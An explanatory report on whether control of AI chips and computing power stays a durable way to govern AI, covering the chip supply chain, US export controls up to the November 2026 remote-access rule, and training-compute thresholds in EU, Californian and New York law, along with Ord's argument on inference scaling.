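# Will control of computing power remain a durable way to govern AI?

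## How control of computing power works as a tool of government

Compute governance is the practice of steering artificial intelligence through what researchers call "compute", meaning the computing power AI runs on and the chips and data centers that supply it. Advanced AI needs many specialised chips that few companies can make. A government that decides who may buy those chips, or can see who is using them, therefore has a say in who builds AI and under what rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

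Both policies took shape when the surest way to get a better model was a bigger training run. Developers can now also get better results by running a model for longer on each question, building software around it so that it can work as an agent, training it on a stronger model's answers, or starting from a model that someone else has put online for free. Control of chips may come to matter less, or it may still matter for some aims and hardly at all for others.

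### From chip-making tools to applications

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI is built from, and each layer depends on the ones beneath it. The bottom layer is the tools for making chips. The most complex of these is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The next layer is fabrication. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that often limits how quickly a chip can run a large model. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of this memory, which is the most expensive part of the finished chip.

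The companies whose names appear on AI chips mostly design them and don't manufacture them. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and designs from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei made up most of the rest. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls cut it off from TSMC.

Finished chips go into data centers, where the largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them at once. Cloud companies rent out much of this capacity over the internet. AI models run in the cloud, and the applications that most people see, such as chatbots and coding tools, are built on those models.

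AI models use compute in two stages, training and inference. During training, chips process a huge body of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Inference is each later use of the finished model. A single training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer, but models produce so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work.

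Training a leading AI model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, estimated that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest freely downloadable models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that wants to use chip controls to stop someone from getting a model therefore does best to act before training ends. Policy so far reflects this, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of proposals for regulating inference, describes current compute governance as "a governance of training".

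### Why governments reach for chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for control. It argues that compute, unlike the other ingredients of AI, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a very concentrated supply chain. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. A shorter account of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), calls suspicion about this "healthy".

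Large AI computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced in 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A cluster that large requires a grid connection, building permits and a building big enough to see in satellite photographs. However, an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs don't show whether the machines inside are training a model or storing files.

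A chip is also excludable, because it is a physical object in somebody's possession. A cloud company can stop a customer from using its chips by cutting off the customer's access. While one customer's job is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use the chip.

Computing power is also easy to quantify. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it performs, and a chip by how many of these operations it can perform per second. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the first threshold, running at full capacity, would need at least a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the second. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore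 calculate the most training its owner could have done with it in a given time.

ASML is the clearest example of concentration in the supply chain. It is the only company that sells EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. An input that many need and few supply is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can deny it to others or set conditions on its sale. Concentration also strengthens the other properties, since a government can count new chips far more easily when they come from a handful of factories than from hundreds.

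Data and algorithms behave quite differently. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a research paper can copy it at almost no cost and pass it on, and deleting the original does nothing about the copies. A thousand people can use the same algorithm at once without getting in each other's way. Skilled people are easier to find than algorithms, but free societies rightly limit how far a state may track or confine them, and nobody has a good unit for measuring talent. Sastry and colleagues summed up the comparison in a set of ratings:

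| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's ratings are judgements, and the "high" marks for compute apply to large clusters of data-center chips. A few chips in an office are about as hard to find as a dataset. As the last column shows, few organisations could produce a leading model in 2024, so supply was concentrated, but the finished model was hard to detect and measure. Controlling chips is largely an indirect way to control models.

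### What a state can do with compute

Sastry and colleagues grouped the uses of compute under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. A government can require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must, or it can register chips as they leave the factory. Cloud companies already have some of the information a regulator wants, such as how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long. They can also see how much internet traffic flows in and out, which helps to distinguish inference from training. A cluster that answers the public constantly exchanges data with the outside world, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored beside it.

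Allocation changes who gets compute. Export controls deny it to some users, while subsidies help others get it. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academics access to computing they could not afford. A more ambitious idea is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy up new chips and release them at a chosen pace, much as states hold back oil. This would let them speed up or slow down the whole field.

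Regulators could use the hardware itself to enforce rules. One proposal is to build chips that exchange data quickly only within a small approved group, to prevent anyone from linking thousands of them into a training cluster. Another would let a regulator switch off chips remotely if their owner broke the rules. Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for governing AI through computing power. No chips of the first kind existed in 2024, when a paper called the whole category "highly speculative". Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, still found that the main policy instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

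### Four purposes

People who favour control of compute often want different things from it. Some want to slow a rival state, while others want to find and regulate the largest developers, keep dangerous capability away from small groups, or check that states are keeping an agreement about AI. These four purposes can call for the same measures, but some can still be achieved after more failures than others.

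The US controls are meant to hold back China's AI, especially its military uses, and they can succeed in part. If some chips get through, China falls less far behind than if none did, but the policy has still achieved something.

Of the ways governments can use compute to govern AI, regulating large developers depends on it least, because these companies have offices, investors and customers, and most of them are not hiding. The amount of compute used to train a model mainly helps regulators identify the few developers that deserve their attention. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) counted only three or four models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at the time.

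Keeping dangerous capability from small groups is much harder, because one failure may be enough to cause harm. A group needs only a model good enough to do harm, not the best in the world. A narrow model might do, and some narrow models take relatively little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

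These cases differ in whether the policy's goal depends on relative or absolute capability. Better methods make any fixed level of capability cheaper each year, so more people can afford it. But as long as extra compute still improves capability, the best models will probably come from the few developers with the most compute. Heim and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024, and it explains much of why people looking at the same trends disagree about whether compute governance is finished. Cheaper training matters little to someone worried about a rival's lead if everyone benefits from it equally, but it may matter a great deal to someone worried about a terrorist group gaining a dangerous capability.

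Verifying an agreement is also demanding because each side must be convinced that the other has no large hidden stock of chips. Under a strict agreement, as Barnett described it, states might ban training runs above a compute limit, move every sizeable cluster into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let other states check all of this. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch even the small clusters able to run it, which Barnett thought might be prohibitively difficult. Military sites are a problem under any agreement, because a state may refuse to open them even when it has nothing to hide there.

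### What would make control last

Control of an input is durable as long as the capability in question still requires that input, there is no easy substitute, and the state can see the input's flow and stop it.

The conditions can fail separately. If better training methods let a developer do with a hundred chips what used to take ten thousand, large clusters become less necessary, even if chips are still well guarded. The target of an embargo has a substitute if it learns to make adequate chips at home or can copy another developer's model instead of training its own. Smugglers can also move chips across borders in bulk while the chips remain essential and irreplaceable.

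The last condition has two parts, and a state can meet one without the other. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Physical goods leave traces of this kind, unlike most stolen model weights. But the records came to light after the servers had arrived.

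New chips matter more than existing ones because AI hardware ages fast, which favours whoever controls the supply. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically stays in use for training the largest models for about four years after its release. Meanwhile, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, roughly three-fifths of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so a country that loses access to new chips falls behind quickly even if it keeps every chip it has. Barnett also judged new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold. The present shortage further strengthens the controller's position. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, argued that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build AI capacity and takes years to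 expand, which gives the United States more power to change what others do by withholding chips or attaching conditions to them.

### Where the compute is

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The figures are based largely on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put it at 78% for the first half of 2026. The report also put China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number. China's share of computing power is much lower because it depends more on weaker chips.

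Other ways of counting give somewhat different answers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of known clusters and put the United States at about 75% of the total and China at 15%. That method misses undiscovered clusters, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese totals as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies at just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could be a large omission. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

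Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding about 71% of the world's AI compute. This makes it easier for the United States to regulate large developers, since most of the machines and their owners fall under American law. American leverage over China depends instead on lithography machines from the Netherlands, fabrication in Taiwan and memory made largely by South Korean companies. It therefore requires the cooperation of governments that have their own reasons to trade with China.

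## US chip controls, from shipped chips to rented ones

American export law deals with goods that cross borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls, deciding which goods need a licence and for which destinations. Under the foreign direct product rule, its authority extends to chips that never enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan falls under US law if its maker used certain American technology to produce it, as the makers of nearly all advanced chips do.

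BIS has used this power on AI chips since October 2022. At first, its rules depended on whether a chip was going to China. From October 2023 they also depended on whether the buyer had a Chinese parent company, and since November 2026 they have also depended on whether a Chinese company will use the chip over a network.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule applied to all of China, not just its armed forces. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the military access to the best commercial AI, so a control on military buyers alone would be largely ineffective.

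The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. But it was easy to design around. Nvidia cut the connection speed of its A100 chip, which sat exactly at the limit, to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processor as fast as before, and sold the result to China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's connection speed, or sell chips whose connection speed the buyer could change later. BIS had also underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips, even though using them is less efficient.

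In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported. It instead judged chips by their processing speed and by that speed relative to the area of silicon, so that sellers could not avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS also began to require licences to export chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were. Nvidia designed another chip to comply with the rules, the H20. It has about 15% of the processing speed of an H100 but faster memory, which suits it better to running models than to training them.

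### Total processing performance

All the later rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). The legal formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so someone working from a data sheet can leave out the 2 and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length.

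TPP includes the bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both speeds give a TPP of roughly 15,800, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one instead of the other. Data sheets often print a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. TPP is calculated from the lower figure.

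| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The main limit in the October 2023 rule was 4,800 TPP, just below the A100.

### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for some countries, and it also controlled the weights of some models. Trusted companies could avoid applying separately for each shipment. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice to exporters, describes a single permit that let an approved owner build data centers anywhere except Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, with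 limits on how much TPP it placed in each region. The rule also at least partly covered renting. A legal summary on JD Supra mentions a certification for rented access, which BIS had to receive before the first shipment for orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

Chip companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another, which took eighteen months. During that time, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used. It is hard to know how many of these the Diffusion Rule would have stopped, since it allowed much trade under licence. Still, the government's control over these chips weakened because it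 chose not to enforce an existing rule, not because the technology had changed.

### Selling the H200

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January, replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, while the B200 exceeds them. Nvidia's H20 paired a slow processor with very fast memory, and the memory limit stops a chip of that design from qualifying if its bandwidth reaches 6,500 gigabytes per second.

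BIS justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argued that the policy helps China build leading models by giving it good chips it would not otherwise have, and that the terms of sale are hard to enforce.

BIS had left the Diffusion Rule in abeyance, which could have led some exporters to conclude that they were free to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified that the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

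Under the resulting rules, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy an H200 for Shanghai or for its own subsidiary in Malaysia, and it had little chance of buying a B200 at all. But it could rent B200s in Malaysia from a non-Chinese owner without needing a licence.

### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains the reasoning. An export happens when somebody sends an item, software or technical information abroad, and a customer who rents time on a distant computer receives none of these. BIS took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server, provided they could not download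 it.

The reasoning was sound enough while export controls aimed to keep the item itself out of foreign hands. A rented machine tool is useful only in the customer's workshop, but a customer can train a model just as well on a rented AI chip two thousand kilometres away, and keep the model afterwards.

Chinese companies saw early that they could rent chips they were barred from buying. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties after the 2022 rule. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology was calling remote access the "path of least resistance" for anyone the controls kept from buying chips.

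BIS now seems to think that some of this business was already illegal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The old rule required a licence for chips exported "for" a company with a Chinese parent, which leaves some room for argument. If a Malaysian operator bought a thousand chips to fulfil a contract with one Chinese tenant, a prosecutor could argue that the chips were for the tenant, and the operator could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014 in its defence.

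### What section 744.24 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies immediately, while the public comments on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

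The central provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, still controls the movement of chips. A supplier needs a licence to send an advanced chip to a data center, or to transfer one within a foreign country, if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Renting out remote access to the chip is still not an export, although news reports have described the rule as treating it as one.

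Much depends on what a supplier knows. Under US export law, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects data centers and exporters to look into who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The section also covers indirect access, so it still applies when a reseller stands between the data center and the Chinese user.

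Suppose an operator in Johor buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later leases 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but US export law treats a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement either. Foreign products with little American content normally fall outside US export law, but section 744.24 does not allow that exception.

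Operators who were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those who continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule. BIS seems to be threatening their future chip deliveries more than claiming that it can shut off their current service. That threat may be enough, because AI hardware goes out of date quickly.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products and videos that online shops and social media show users. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

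### How much computing power is "significant"

The section applies above 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s or H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Nvidia sells its B200-generation chips in racks of 72, so four racks fall under the threshold and five exceed it.

This is a small cluster by current standards. Barnett estimated that training a leading model took 10,000 chips or more. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about five months (1.3 × 10⁷ seconds). Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of a chip's peak speed, so it would take more than a year. The clusters that American companies had to report under the 2023 executive order were over a hundred times larger.

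BIS has therefore set the line far below what a leading developer needs for training, which leaves a wide margin for error. The rule adds together a customer's chips at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and copy data between them as a single system. This leaves some room for evasion, because an operator can split the chips between sites that aren't linked. If the Johor operator had leased a customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Thailand, on a shared network, the total would be 15.8 million TPP and the operator would need a licence. Without a link, each site would come to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the line.

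That rule is fairly hard to evade for training, because a developer who wants 10,000 chips to work on one model has to connect them, which puts them over the threshold. But copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so for inference a Chinese company could in principle serve its customers from dozens of unconnected sites with 700 H100s each. It would need to find dozens of willing operators, and the cost would be higher.

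AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm thinks Chinese developers may move their training to China and run their models abroad. If they do, section 744.24 will have affected where they train more than whether they can use foreign chips.

The section also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, for example in Virginia. The licence applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands in a foreign country, and BIS refers throughout to "overseas" data centers.

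### Five more countries

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries "higher than normal". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with an American parent don't need the licence but must meet a reporting condition, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Shipments already on their way on November 19 have about a month to arrive. BIS says it may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a ban on particular companies if a government tolerates evasion.

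The country licence helps where section 744.24 is weakest, which is when an exporter sells to a Malaysian data center and genuinely doesn't know who will rent the chips. BIS can ask who that will be before the chips leave, and it doesn't have to prove what the exporter knew.

The rule also makes it harder to have AI chips made to order. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-center chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country subject to the licence requirement, or has a parent company there. Without the change, a Chinese-owned design firm in Singapore might have had a foreign factory make the kind of chips it could not buy from Nvidia. Finally, the rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule.

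### Objections and doubts

Large companies have said little publicly about this rule. Nvidia, which fought the Diffusion Rule, declined to comment. Most of the early criticism comes from lawyers who advise the industry. Morrison Foerster suggests raising the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites with BIS before comments close on January 19, 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers. Separating them is expensive for a cloud company, which makes money by moving work to whichever machines are free.

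The wider economic objection is that limits on renting hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, written about earlier bills with a similar aim, accepted that such limits would hinder hostile states but argued that they would probably hold back AI development in the United States too. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled in the two weeks after the rule came out. Because that total includes delays, some of the business may return once BIS starts to issue licences. The exemptions for American-owned data centers and recommender systems answer part of the objection, but a Thai or Brazilian cloud company with no Chinese customers must now wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need.

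Other critics doubt that the rule will work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no evidence for its choice of the five countries and no measure of success. It also questions whether BIS needed new licences or only better enforcement of the old ones. There is public evidence for Malaysia, at least, in the customs records that Juniewicz compared. The question about enforcement is harder to answer. Every new licence requirement gives BIS more applications to read and more customers to check, and a company already lying about its buyers can also lie on a licence application.

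But Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. The alternative under discussion was to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist it and that the Commerce Department had not. Koren's point seems right, because a blacklisted company can reappear under another name, whereas the new rule covers a whole class of customers. But the rule works only if somebody investigates companies like Megaspeed, and the government was divided on that.

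The division shows in how the rule came about. BIS, which now has to enforce the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The rule appeared as President Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi Jinping. Trump said that one side in his administration wanted to be friendly with China, that the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. He has announced technology restrictions before such meetings in the past. An administration can trade away an interim final rule as easily as it can issue one, and the Diffusion Rule stopped having any effect without being formally repealed.

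### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. BIS could then license chip rentals directly instead of relying on controls over the movement of chips, including when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology described access to computing power hosted in the United States as one of the bill's main concerns.

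The bill would give BIS a power that an administration could choose not to use, and would not ban anything by itself. If BIS used the power, cloud companies would have to check their customers more closely. The bill has bipartisan support. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) lists two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as backers of the Senate version. But the Senate appears not to have voted on it by early December 2026. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, about six weeks before existing data centers must have their licences under the new rule.

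## Training-compute thresholds and the problem of inference

Export controls restrict who may have chips, while compute thresholds apply to developers who already have them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer is subject to legal duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. Existing thresholds count the compute used to make a model but not the compute used to run it.

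Legislators want to regulate the most powerful models without burdening everyone else, but nobody can list a model's abilities before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defence of setting thresholds by training compute, argues that this compute correlates with capability and risk, that a developer can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it.

### How the triggers work

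The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The notice may be due before training starts, because developers plan the use of so many chips in advance. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or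 impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and two states have since adopted that number. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above it. These "frontier developers" must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models.

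New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same two tests. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original version defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million on compute, including over $5 million on one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also covered some models distilled from (trained on the outputs of) frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text has no such clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul had found the original too unspecific. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they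 take effect on January 1, 2027.

California also narrowed its law before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. A state department will review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. The European threshold is therefore easier to update than the Californian one.

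### What counts as training

California and New York count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on more specialised data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The European Commission specifies in more detail what counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a "teacher" model used in distillation.

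Developers do this accounting themselves. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which matters little when models differ by factors of ten. A bigger weakness is that, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

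### The arithmetic of training and use

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a model uses each of its weights (also called parameters) in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much again. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the standard approximations:

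Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

Running a model therefore takes more total compute than training it once the model has processed over three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The formulas suit models that use all their weights for every token. They also leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text, so very long answers take somewhat more compute than the formulas give.

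Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations
- Answers needed to match training: 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁴ = 30 billion

At a billion answers a day, the model uses more computing power in a month of answering than it took to train. If it works through 100,000 tokens before each answer, as a model set to reason at length might, it passes that point after only 300 million answers. At the same rate that takes about seven hours, though the developer would need a hundred times as many chips to run it.

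The law does not take any of this into account. The model's training compute is 40% below the European threshold, and it remains below it however much compute anyone uses to run the model.

### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this omission could break the whole approach. Inference scaling means getting better answers from the same model by spending more compute each time it is used. Earlier research had found that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the long first stage of training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

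Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would still fall below every threshold in force.

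The 100-billion-parameter model needs less extra inference to reach the thresholds. A hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to adding 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, a factor of about 25, so the model performs as if its training had taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Replacing 0.7 with the lowest and highest of the earlier estimates gives a range of 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶, all of which is above the European threshold and most of which is above the American one.

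Running every query this way would be very expensive. But a user can save the extra inference for a few important tasks, whereas training costs the same whatever people later ask. Ord points out that a model could generate trillions of tokens for a single question before the cost rivalled that of training it. He thought OpenAI's deep research, an agent that investigates questions online, might already have outperformed a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while technically falling below that threshold.

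### Where the gains level off

Ord's main caveat is that many ways of using extra inference compute stop helping beyond some point. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that for most abilities the gains then stop. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that the gains continue for longer, with 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute replacing a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

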